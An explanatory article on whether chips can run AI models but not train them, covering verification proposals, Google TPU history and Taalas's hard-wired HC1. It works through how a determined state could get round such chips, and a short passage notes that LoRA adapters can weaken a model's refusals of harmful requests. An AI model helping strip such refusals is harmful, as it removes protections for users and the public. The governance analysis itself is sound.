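# Inference-only AI chips: can hardware be made to run AI models but not train them?

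## What is an inference-only chip, and why would anyone want one?

An inference-only chip can run a finished AI model but cannot practically help make a new one. Running a finished model, as ChatGPT does when it answers a question, is called inference. Making the model is called training. Today both are mostly done on the same accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Some AI policy researchers want to separate the two in hardware, so that a country could own a great many chips for using AI without also owning the means to build more powerful AI.

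### Training and inference in a network with two weights

A very small neural network shows the difference. Suppose it estimates a taxi fare from the length of the ride, using two numbers called weights, 0.5 and 3. For a ride of 2 kilometres, it multiplies 2 by the first weight to get 1, then multiplies 1 by the second weight to get a fare of 3 dollars. The 1 is an activation, an intermediate value that belongs to this particular input. (Real networks also apply a non-linear step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which would leave the 1 unchanged.) The calculation from input to output is called the forward pass. Inference consists only of forward passes, and the weights stay at 0.5 and 3 however many fares the network estimates.

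If the true fare was 5 dollars, the guess was 2 dollars short, and squaring that gap gives an error of 4. Training changes the weights to shrink this error, which requires calculating how the error responds to each weight. The computer does this in the backward pass, which starts from the error and works back towards the input. At the current guess, the error falls at a rate of 4 for each extra dollar. Raising the second weight raises the guess in proportion to the activation, so the error changes at a rate of −4 × 1 = −4. The effect of raising the first weight depends on both the second weight and the input, so the error changes at a rate of −4 × 3 × 2 = −24. These two numbers, −24 and −4, form the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.74 and 3.04, the next forward pass gives a fare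 of about 4.50 dollars, and the error drops to about 0.25.

A large language model is trained the same way, but with hundreds of billions of weights or more, and with a vast amount of text instead of taxi rides. The first and usually largest round of training is called pre-training, and later rounds that adjust the finished model are called post-training. In the taxi example, the backward pass used only multiplication, as the forward pass did. But the computer also had to keep the activation for the backward pass, which then overwrote the weights, something inference never does.

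### Three meanings of the label, and a test of cost

People use "inference-only" to mean one of three things. The loosest meaning is that the maker sells the chip for inference, as with Amazon's Inferentia, Groq's chips and a chip called Sohu. Inferentia, at least, has turned out to be usable for training. A stricter meaning is that the chip can train models, but so slowly, or with so much help from other hardware, that training costs many times what it would on an ordinary accelerator. The strictest meaning is that no program can make the chip do useful training work.

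Incapacity sounds like the thing a government should ask for, but it is very hard to establish. If a chip could do nothing but the forward pass of the taxi network, a second computer could still work out the gradient and send back new weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a highly competent adversary to find routes of this kind, either by moving the missing operations to other chips or by approximating them. (Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.)

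Policy does not usually require a chip to be incapable of training. To stop a large training run, the chip only has to make the run too expensive to be worth starting. The relevant measure is therefore the training penalty, which is the cost of a run on the restricted chip divided by its cost on an ordinary accelerator.

How large the penalty must be to deter training depends on who is doing it. A twofold penalty might stop a company with competitors, but probably not a state that believes its security is at stake. Scher and Thiergart discuss a related problem, in which a state slows its training down so that it looks like inference from outside. They think such a state could accept a 20% slowdown, and that even a doubling of the time "may not be a prohibitive slowdown".

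Time also wears the penalty down. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year, on an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. For a run that would take three months on ordinary accelerators, and the same number of restricted chips, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Training penalty | Length of the run | Time until better algorithms cancel the penalty |
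|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.6 months | about 2 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | about 8 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | about 2 years |
| 100 times | 25 years | about 4 years |

The last column assumes that the trend continues and that new algorithms help the restricted chip as much as any other. They might help it more, since a state that owned a million such chips would have a strong reason to look for training methods that suit them. A penalty that is large enough for a small buyer may also be far too weak for a large one. With a tenfold penalty, a million inference-only chips could still do as much training as 100,000 ordinary accelerators, and frontier development takes thousands.

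### Selling chips abroad, and keeping services alive during a halt

One proposed use is in exports. A country that leads in chipmaking could sell inference-only chips to a rival, or to a country it only partly trusts. The buyer's hospitals and offices could then run AI models, while the seller kept most of the hardware used to train them. American export rules have had a similar aim, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticises them for restricting training while neglecting China's capacity for inference. Exports are demanding because the seller may never see the chip again, so the penalty on training has to last for the chip's whole working life and withstand the buyer's best engineers without any inspections.

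The other use is in verifying an international agreement to stop large training runs. This is difficult because each side wants proof that the other is not training in secret, but neither wants foreign inspectors reading code that may be among its most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe three steps: locate the chips, set aside those that could not support a large training run, and check what the rest are doing. Most of the intrusion comes in the last step. Inference-only chips would be set aside before then, because an inspector would only have to confirm which chips a building holds and that nobody has tampered with them.

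Without a way to allow inference but prevent training, the fallback is to turn the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, suggests that if states do not trust the monitoring of chips, they might, as a last resort, disconnect their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the machines have no power. That would be convincing, but it would also end the economic benefits of inference, making restraint much more expensive.

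MIRI has published a full draft of such an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of basic arithmetic operations a run uses) and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is mainly meant to stop large modifications of existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit for training runs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The agreement would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would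 have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. People could still use the versions of ChatGPT that exist when the agreement starts, developers of self-driving cars and medical systems could get exemptions, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision.

The draft relies on inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and eventually mechanisms on the chips themselves, rather than on inference-only chips. Where these cannot give enough assurance, it requires the operator to switch the hardware off. A chip with a high training penalty would be most valuable in those cases, because it could stay on. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", so a run that avoided the backward pass would still count. It also restricts research on the design of more efficient AI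 chips. On a plain reading, that could cover a new inference chip, which is a reason to finish the design before an agreement starts.

All this assumes that the danger comes from training. Scher and colleagues say that if a model already exists that could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much.

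A more recent proposal would extend the idea to consumer electronics. "Plan A", a scenario for a deal between the United States and China, concentrates on data-centre chips and initially exempts phones and laptops. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives some support for this exemption. It predicts that inference chips in smartphones will not be suited to training the most powerful models, which takes large numbers of chips with fast links between them. But enough devices could partly make up for this. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan from July 2026, gives an estimate that 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, could train one frontier model. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan suggests capping the number of ordinary chips,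 redesigning them so that they cannot train AI, or both, with no limit on the redesigned chips.

### How ready the idea is

In their catalogue of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of "inference-only manufacturing" as "medium" and estimate a development time of one to four years. Elsewhere in the report they are more cautious, saying that developing and testing such chips would take at least two years and that the task may prove "extremely difficult or effectively impossible". Mass production would still have to follow, because the chips would need to make up a substantial share of the world's computing power before they could matter much to an agreement. Nobody had yet designed such a chip, so the "medium" rating is best read as a rough guess.

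Scher and Thiergart complain that companies selling inference chips try to make them excel at inference but typically do nothing to make them bad at training. Some of these chips may be poor at training by accident, because they carry out operations in a fixed order that suits inference and lack the corresponding operations for the backward pass. Scher and Thiergart think this could already be very useful for domestic regulation, where developers are less capable than a state, more inclined to obey the law and more likely to have whistleblowers on staff. They do not trust it to stop a government. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, similarly says that Groq's chips and Sohu would probably be inefficient at pre-training, if they worked at all, but that a determined state might manage to use them. MIRI instead wants chips deliberately designed to prevent training.

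A deliberate design would still depend on a prediction about how people will build AI. Scher and Thiergart count inference-only chips, along with limits on the cabling between groups of chips, among the methods that are highly specific to the current paradigm, in which developers pre-train large transformer language models. If the paradigm changed, inspectors who read code would only have to learn what the new code does, but a chip's circuits would stay the same. There are already signs of change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes a warning that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance, as models gain more from computation at the time of use and the two workloads become more alike. An inference-only chip would take two years or more to develop and then stay in service for several years, so its designers would have to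 anticipate training methods that nobody has invented yet, including some that people will invent because the chip exists.

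## Why can the chips that run AI models also train them?

Most of the computation in both training and running a neural network is matrix multiplication. A chip that multiplies matrices fast enough to run a large model can therefore already perform the main operation needed to train one. Training also requires more arithmetic, more memory, a wider numerical range and faster links between chips than inference does.

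### One layer, three multiplications

A matrix is a table of numbers. In a language model, each layer receives a matrix X with one row of activations for every token (a word or a piece of one). The layer multiplies X by its own matrix of weights, W, and passes on the result:

Y = XW

The chip computes each entry of Y by multiplying a row of X by a column of W, number by number, and adding up the products. Inference repeats this in each layer until the model produces an output.

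In training, the backward pass comes to the same layer from the other end. It brings a matrix called dY, which holds the rate at which the error changes as each entry of Y changes. From dY the chip has to calculate two more matrices:

dX = dY · Wᵀ

dW = Xᵀ · dY

The superscript T means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. dW is this layer's share of the gradient, and dX goes back to the previous layer, which uses it as its own dY.

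In the taxi network, every matrix has a single entry. The second layer has W = 3 and dY = −4, so it passes dX = −4 × 3 = −12 back to the first layer, which multiplies it by the 2 kilometres to get its gradient of −24. With several rides at once, dW sums each weight's effect over all the rides. If two rides had activations of 1 and 2 and dY values of −4 and −2, then dW would be 1 × −4 + 2 × −2 = −8. The sum runs down a column of X, which is why X has to be transposed.

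All three products take the same amount of work. If a layer has *a* inputs and *b* outputs and processes *n* tokens, each product takes *n* × *a* × *b* multiplications and about as many additions. The layer has *a* × *b* weights, so each product takes about 2 operations per weight per token. Inference uses one product and training uses three, so inference takes 2 operations per weight per token and training takes 6.

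*FPRaker* (Awad, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2020), which presents a design for a training processor, attributes most of the work in training to these three products. The rest, including the weight update, is mostly simple arithmetic on one entry at a time. For example, if a layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the backward pass keeps the gradient wherever the number was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere.

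### Attention needs what training needs

Of the three products, Xᵀ · dY looks like the easiest to stop a chip from computing. In XW, the weights stay the same from one user's question to the next, so a designer can load them once and build the rest of the chip around them, but both matrices in Xᵀ · dY are newly computed each time.

Google's first TPU, deployed in its data centres in 2015, had this kind of design. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a matrix unit that multiplied activations by a 256-by-256 block of constant weights. The weights came from their own memory, which was read-only during inference, and the results went into a separate buffer. None of the instructions the paper lists moves a result from that buffer into the weight memory. To calculate Xᵀ · dY, a programmer would apparently have had to send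 one of the matrices to the host computer and back over a fairly slow connection, loading it as weights.

The networks of the time did not need a more flexible chip. The six programs in the paper made up 95% of Google's inference work and had between 5 million and 100 million weights each. None was a transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models use.

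Transformers depend on a step called attention, in which the model works out how much each token should draw on the others. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer first multiplies its input by three sets of weights to get the queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), each with one row per token. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ compares every query with every key and gives a table of scores. Dividing the scores by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps them from growing too large. Softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to one, and multiplying by V blends the values in those proportions. Q, K and V all depend on the user's text, so the chip cannot store any of them in advance.

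A chip that runs transformers must be able to multiply two matrices that it has just calculated, one of them transposed. Training uses the same kind of multiplication to compute Xᵀ · dY. The other backward product, dY · Wᵀ, is easier because one of its matrices is the stored weights. The chip must also write to memory constantly, since serving systems keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache and add to it with every new token. A chip for the networks of 2015 could do without either ability, but almost any chip that runs a language model on its own now has both.

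This establishes which operations the chip can perform, but not how fast. According to Patel and Singh, about two-thirds of the operations in a transformer layer are in its feed-forward part, where one of the two matrices being multiplied is always a set of weights. A designer could build a large multiplier for fixed weights and a small one for attention. Training would then have to run at least the dW products, a third of its work, on the small one. Mainstream accelerators instead use the same matrix units for both.

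### A model with 70 billion weights

Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion weights, gives a sense of the quantities. At 2 operations per weight, running it takes 140 billion operations per token, and training takes 420 billion. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which Patel and Singh convert into about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly six times the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft agreement. The same arithmetic would let the finished model process 45 trillion tokens for its users. (The rule of 2 and 6 leaves out the multiplications inside attention that involve no weights. These are a small part of the total for short texts, but they grow with the square of the length.)

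The difference in memory is larger. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the finished model takes up 70 GB. Training it with Adam, the most common optimizer, takes about 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 bytes for a 16-bit copy of the weight, which the multiplications use
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy, which receives the updates
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, which Adam uses to set the size of each step

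For 70 billion weights, this comes to 1,120 GB, not counting the activations, which the computer must either store for the backward pass or recalculate.

Serving also needs memory for more than the weights. By Patel and Singh's figures, the KV cache for this model takes 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and about 43 GB for one of 128,000, and every user needs a separate cache. Makers therefore give serving chips a lot of memory. Google's newest serving chip, the TPU 8i, has 288 GB, so four of them could hold the 1,120 GB that training requires, with 32 GB to spare.

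Training needs a wide range of numbers because its changes to a model's weights are often tiny. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values. If these are spread evenly from −1 to 1, they are about 0.008 apart, so a training step that should move a weight by 0.0001 is rounded away and the weight stays the same. If this happens at every step, the model never learns. Rounding does less harm in inference because inference does not have to accumulate small changes.

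Google's solution was a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which uses 8 bits for the exponent (the scale of the number) and 7 for its digits, compared with 5 and 10 in the usual 16-bit format. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had found range matters more than precision in neural networks. The format can represent a very small gradient, but its values just above 1 are almost 0.01 apart, which is why each weight also has a 32-bit copy.

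A wide numeric range is useful in inference too. Patel and Singh report that in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few activations are often around a hundred times larger than the rest, and simple rounding to 8-bit integers then seriously reduces accuracy. Software can work around this problem, but Patterson (2021), in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, concluded from Google's early chips that some inference tasks need floating-point numbers, which include an exponent. Meanwhile, developers have learned to do part of their training in formats as narrow as 4 bits, so training and inference are converging on similar number formats.

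Training and inference differ most in communication. In a large training run, groups of chips process different pieces of text, and they have to combine their gradients before any of them can update the weights. At 16 bits each, the gradients of this model come to 140 GB at every step. Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025, has six links to its neighbours, each of which can send 100 GB a second, so one chip could send 140 GB in about a quarter of a second. An ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet connection would take about 11 seconds. Suppose that 1,024 Ironwoods work at 40% of their top 16-bit speed and that each step covers 4 million tokens. The arithmetic for a step then takes about 1.8 seconds. Communication over the fast links adds modestly to that time, and some of it can overlap with the arithmetic, but over Ethernet the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

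Serving involves much smaller messages. Users' requests are independent of each other, and if the model occupies several chips, passing a token's activations from one layer to the next means sending about 16 kilobytes. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that inference in data centres usually ran on a single chip before language models. Models have since outgrown single chips, so serving now needs a fast network too, although low latency matters more than high bandwidth.

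| Llama 3 70B | Serving | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 140 billion | 420 billion |
| Memory for weights, gradients and optimizer | 70 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Further memory | KV cache, 1.3 to 43 GB per conversation | Activations for the backward pass |
| Data passing between chips | About 16 KB per token at each hand-over | 140 GB of gradients per step |

### Text generation waits for memory, and training for arithmetic

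A language model answers a question in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole question at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the weights.

Decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. The TPU 8i can read 8,601 GB a second from its main memory, so reading 70 GB of weights for each token takes about 8 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 120 tokens a second. The 140 billion operations for each token would take less than 0.03 milliseconds, even at half the chip's top 4-bit speed, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

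Operators improve on this by serving many users together, so the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. On these figures, the chip would have to serve nearly 300 users at once before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. But it also has to read a separate KV cache for each user, so memory bandwidth usually remains the limit.

A training step covers millions of tokens, and each weight that a chip reads can be used for thousands of them. Memory bandwidth therefore matters much less than in inference, and training speed depends on arithmetic and on the links used to combine the gradients. One way to separate the two jobs may be to build a chip with plenty of memory bandwidth and very little arithmetic capacity.

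Prefill makes it harder to build a chip that can run models but not train them. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as similar to training, because it processes all the input tokens in parallel and arithmetic often limits its speed. People who give a model long documents or large bodies of code need a chip that is good at prefill. Operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, so a decode-only chip is conceivable, but someone would still have to own the chips that do prefill.

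### Google's TPUs from 2015 to 2026

Google's first TPU was an inference-only chip in a fairly strict sense. Google started the project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. Its engineers had the chip designed, built and running in 15 months, while the company bought ordinary GPUs for training.

By late 2014, before the chip was in service, the team had concluded that training was holding back the production of new models. In the talk *ML*, Jouppi (2024), one of the TPU's main designers, recalls that people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build. Google built one anyway and deployed it in 2017.

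*Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google got from its first TPU design to its second. The designers kept the matrix unit and mostly changed what surrounded it. They replaced the separate buffers with a single working memory, and replaced a fixed circuit that could only apply the non-linear step with a general-purpose unit for arithmetic on rows of numbers. The main memory had only fed weights into the matrix unit, so they connected it to the rest of the chip. They also switched to high-bandwidth memory and added links to other chips, since training one of Google's production models on a single chip would have taken between 60 and 400 days. The new TPU used bfloat16 instead of 8-bit integers.

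Serving language models now also requires most of these additions, including the bandwidth, the links, the flexible memory and usually the wider number formats. The first TPU could leave them out because it ran small networks without attention, so it is weak evidence that a modern inference chip could do the same.

Google returned to inference chips in 2020 with the TPU v4i, which had one core and a different design from its first inference chip. A training chip with two cores, the TPU v4, followed. *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) describes the training chip as a superset of the inference chip, with two of the same cores, twice the high-bandwidth memory and a three-dimensional network instead of a two-dimensional one. Two inference chips therefore had the same cores and as much high-bandwidth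 memory as one training chip.

Other makers did much the same. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that inference versions had historically been scaled-down training systems, with fewer or smaller chips, and that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models.

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving. Most of the figures below come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The two chips have the same link speed, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

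| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (million billion operations a second) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Fast memory on the chip | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Link speed | 19.2 Tbit/s | 19.2 Tbit/s |
| Chips in the largest pod | 9,600 | 1,152 |

Google's serving chip, the 8i, has more memory and bandwidth than its training chip, and about 80% of the arithmetic speed. If only arithmetic speed mattered, it would take about 1.25 serving chips to replace one training chip, a gap that two or three months of better algorithms would close. The true gap is probably larger, because Google designed the 8i's network for quick small messages and its pods (groups of chips with fast links to one another) are about an eighth of the size. But pod size does not limit the size of a training run, since Google trained Gemini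 2.5 across several pods in more than one data centre.

Google does not claim that the 8i is unable to train models. Vahdat writes in the company's launch announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, that "both chips can run various workloads". Gupta and Mugazambi describe the 8i as optimized for post-training as well as serving, because much of post-training is generating text. The same program code runs on both chips.

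Some smaller companies have specialised further. Groq and Cerebras originally relied entirely on fast on-chip memory, which suits decode very well. Language models soon outgrew it, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external memory. Patel and Singh list Etched (which makes Sohu) and d-Matrix among the start-ups designing chips specifically for transformers. These companies remain a small part of the market. Nvidia-style GPUs, which are sold for both training and inference, still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, according to an estimate cited by Patel and Singh.

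### Why makers keep their chips general

A chip takes a long time to pay for itself. Jouppi estimates more than a year for design, more than a year for deployment and at least six years of service, so designers have to guess what models will look like up to eight years ahead. When the team was planning the first TPU, he proposed a hard-wired circuit for convolution, an operation that image-recognition networks rely on, but the idea was dropped after a day. Convolutions soon came in new shapes and sizes, and within a couple of years image recognition was only a small part of the chips' work.

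The record since then supports his caution. In 2016, simple layered networks made up 61% of Google's neural-network workload. Transformers made up 21% of it 15 months after they were first published and 74% by 2026, while the recurrent networks once used for translation and speech had almost disappeared. Jouppi and colleagues stress that later generations of the 2017 training chip kept its basic layout through these changes and mainly added more and faster parts.

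Jouppi concluded that it is better to give up the last 10 to 20% of optimization than to risk a chip that is obsolete after a year. That figure comes from a slide in a talk and seems to be more an engineer's rule of thumb than a measurement. Google reports up to 80% more inference per dollar from the 8i than from Ironwood, but that comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of specializing, because it includes everything else that improved between the two generations.

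Shared software is another reason to make chips that can do both. If the same programs and number formats work for training and serving, a company can train a model overnight and put it into service the next day. When the formats differ, engineers have to convert the model and check that it still gives good answers. Jouppi mentions a case in which subtle conversion problems delayed a model by months. Conversion can also reduce accuracy, and some customers, such as Google's advertising business, tolerate very little loss.

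A general chip is also easier to keep in use. An operator can use it to serve customers during the day and train models at night, or move it to serving once newer chips are used for training. An inference-only chip would lack that flexibility, so its buyers would want a lower price or better performance in return. If Jouppi's figure of 10 to 20% is about right, makers would have little extra performance to offer. An export rule that permitted only inference-only chips would give makers more reason to build them, since they could then sell to customers they could not otherwise supply.

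## What could be left out of a chip so that it cannot train?

Jouppi's figure of 10 to 20% comes from chips that can load any model. A chip with one model's weights built into its circuits can run that model roughly ten times as fast as other hardware, but it cannot learn new weights. Permanent weights are therefore the strongest limit a designer could choose. The alternatives are weight memory that is slow to rewrite or wears out, low-precision arithmetic, a small memory, a fixed order of operations, and few links to other chips. Engineers can work around most of these, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the penalty for each workaround.

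### Weights that are part of the circuit

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, unveiled a chip of this kind in February 2026. Its HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and cannot run any other model.

A factory prints a chip in layers, using a stencil called a mask for each one. In the HC1, two of the metal layers determine the weights, so the factory fixes the weights and no program can change them. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic as saying that a single transistor both stores a four-bit weight and does the multiplication with it. Taalas is keeping the method secret. A separate, rewritable memory on the chip holds the KV cache.

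This removes the main bottleneck in generating text, which is reading the weights from memory for every token. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest competitor. At 4 bits per weight, a conventional chip would have to read 68,000 GB a second to match that speed, about eight times the memory bandwidth of Google's TPU 8i. Bajic also says that the system costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas ran the speed tests itself, and single-user speed is the measure that favors it most, because GPUs make up much of the difference by serving many users each time they read the weights.

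The HC1 cannot do the last step of training, which is updating the weights. Even if another computer calculated the whole gradient and found that a weight of 3 should become 3.04, the chip could not store the new value. Its next forward pass would use 3 again, so its activations would come from the outdated model. The only way to change the weight is to make another chip, which takes Taalas two months. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 3.75 million updates, which would take more than 600,000 years at two months each.

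The HC1 does leave one kind of training open. Its rewritable memory can hold low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights that modify a layer without replacing its main weights. With an adapter, the layer computes

Y = XW + XAB

where W stays fixed and only the two narrow matrices A and B can change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. An adapter can teach a model a task or a style, and it can also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. Nobody should expect it to turn an 8-billion-weight model into a frontier one.

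The chip would still need help to train an adapter in the usual way. The gradients for A and B depend on dY, which has to be passed back through every later layer, and each of those layers requires computing dY · Wᵀ. A circuit built to multiply by W cannot necessarily multiply by Wᵀ. The simplest solution is to train the adapter on an ordinary GPU with a copy of the same open model, then load the adapter onto the HC1.

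The circuits that compute attention could provide another way to train on a hard-wired chip. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for building entire networks out of fixed materials, points out that hard-wired weights don't help with the KV cache or with attention's multiplication of activations by other activations. A hard-wired chip therefore needs some ordinary multipliers, which an engineer could in principle use to train a different model. For Llama 3.1 8B and a text of 1,000 tokens, these attention products take about 0.5 billion operations per token, compared with 16 billion for the weights. At 17,000 tokens a second, attention takes about 9 trillion operations a second, roughly 1% of what an H100 can do. The engineer would need about a hundred HC1s to match one H100, assuming that Taalas made these circuits programmable.

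That share grows with the length of the text. After 128,000 tokens, attention needs about 67 billion operations for each new token, four times as many as the weights need. A customer who wants to give the model whole books or large codebases needs a chip with much more general-purpose arithmetic, which would also make the chip better at training.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart listed inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development would have to start early. Taalas had already been working on one for about a year, for purely commercial reasons. Its chip, the HC1, nearly meets the strictest definition of "inference-only" for the main weights of the model it runs.

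### What a permanent model costs its owner

Llama 3.1 8B dates from mid-2024 and was already old when the HC1 appeared. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, a compressed version even runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. The HC1 cannot be updated to run newer models, whereas a GPU bought in 2024 can run models from 2026.

The owner cannot properly correct the model either. If the model gives dangerous medical advice, the owner can load an adapter or filter the answers, but the faulty weights remain. The chip analysts at XPU.pub think Taalas's design has some more flexibility through "layer maps and codebooks". A codebook is a table that gives the value each stored code stands for, so changing one entry would shift every weight with that code. This might help with calibration, but it is too crude to teach the model anything.

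Bajic admits that the mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights in the first-generation chip, HC1, also makes its answers somewhat worse than the same model's on a GPU. The next generation, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format.

Taalas deals with ageing by making new chips cheaply. Only two layers change, so a customer does not have to pay for a complete redesign. The Next Platform reports Taalas's estimate that training a model costs 100 times as much as having chips made for it in reasonable volume. For a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model, the chips would be a modest extra cost, provided that the model stays in use long enough.

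The cost rises quickly with the size of the model. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. Giving every weight its own multiplier would take more than 200 different chips. A set of masks for one chip costs about 30 million dollars, so the masks alone would cost about 6 billion dollars.

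Their solution relies on each 4-bit weight having only 16 possible values. If two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both have the weight *a*, then *a*x₁ + *a*x₂ equals *a*(x₁ + x₂), so the circuit can add the inputs first and multiply once. A neuron in this model has 2,880 inputs. The design sorts them by weight into 16 groups, adds up each group, and does 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. An input's weight is then set only by which group its wire leads to. These wires are all in the upper metal layers, so the chips can share 60 of their 70 masks. The model fits on 16 chips at an estimated cost of 184 million dollars, and a later version with new weights would cost another 44 million.

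Nobody has made these chips, and the estimates come from a detailed layout. Liu and colleagues calculate that their design would process more than 5,000 times as many tokens a second as an H100. That implies only 45 tokens a second for the H100, about what one would expect if it served a single user. In their more useful cost comparison, the hard-wired system would do about 8.6 times as much work per dollar as a cluster of H100s over three years, with new weights every year.

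The upper metal layers can be printed with older lithography machines than the rest of the chip. A country without the most advanced machines might therefore be able to buy unfinished chips and add the weights of its own models. An exporter who wanted to control which models the chips run would have to finish the chips before selling them.

How much the loss of flexibility matters depends on the policy. For an exported chip, ageing is a serious drawback to the buyer, but the seller might welcome it because the buyer would have to buy new chips for each new model. Under an agreement that stops the training of new models, a permanent model would lose much less of its value because nobody would release a better one. Inspectors could also compare the masks with a list of approved models. But governments would have to be confident that an approved model was safe before a factory made a million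 copies that nobody could repair.

Chipmakers now take the idea seriously. AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced in August that it was buying Taalas. It completed the purchase in November for about 2.9 billion dollars, up to 1.4 billion of which depends on conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Taalas's HC2 should hold 20 billion weights per chip, so 50 chips could run a model with a trillion. Hard-wired chips exchange so little data that the PCI-Express connections found in any server are enough to join them.

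AMD, however, wants to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs and does not plan to sell it on its own. Insiders cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026) say the GPUs would process the user's question and the Taalas chips would generate the answer. A customer who bought that system would own hardware that can train models. An inference-only version would have to leave out the GPUs and use the hard-wired chips to process the questions too, as the HC1 already does.

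### Weight memory that is slow to rewrite or wears out

A less drastic design would let the owner replace the model but limit how quickly or how many times. The weights could be stored in memory that takes an hour to rewrite, or that fails after several thousand rewrites, as some kinds of flash memory do. An honest user who changes models every few months would hardly notice either limit, but both would hinder training, which normally changes every weight at every step.

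Making the weights replaceable uses up much of the space that hard-wiring saves. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) reports that, on an experimental superconducting chip, weights that the owner loads once per model need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as permanent ones, plus the memory to store them. The ratio would be different for ordinary silicon, but a replaceable-weight chip would probably lose a large part of Taalas's advantage.

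At one hour per rewrite, 3.75 million updates would take more than 400 years, so an engineer would avoid rewriting the main weights at every step. The engineer could instead train an adapter in ordinary memory for 1,000 steps, add AB to the main weights, and start again with a fresh adapter. That requires only 3,750 rewrites, which many kinds of flash would withstand and which would take 156 days. A three-month run would then take about eight months, or 2.7 times as long. If each rewrite took a full day, the run would take more than 40 times as long.

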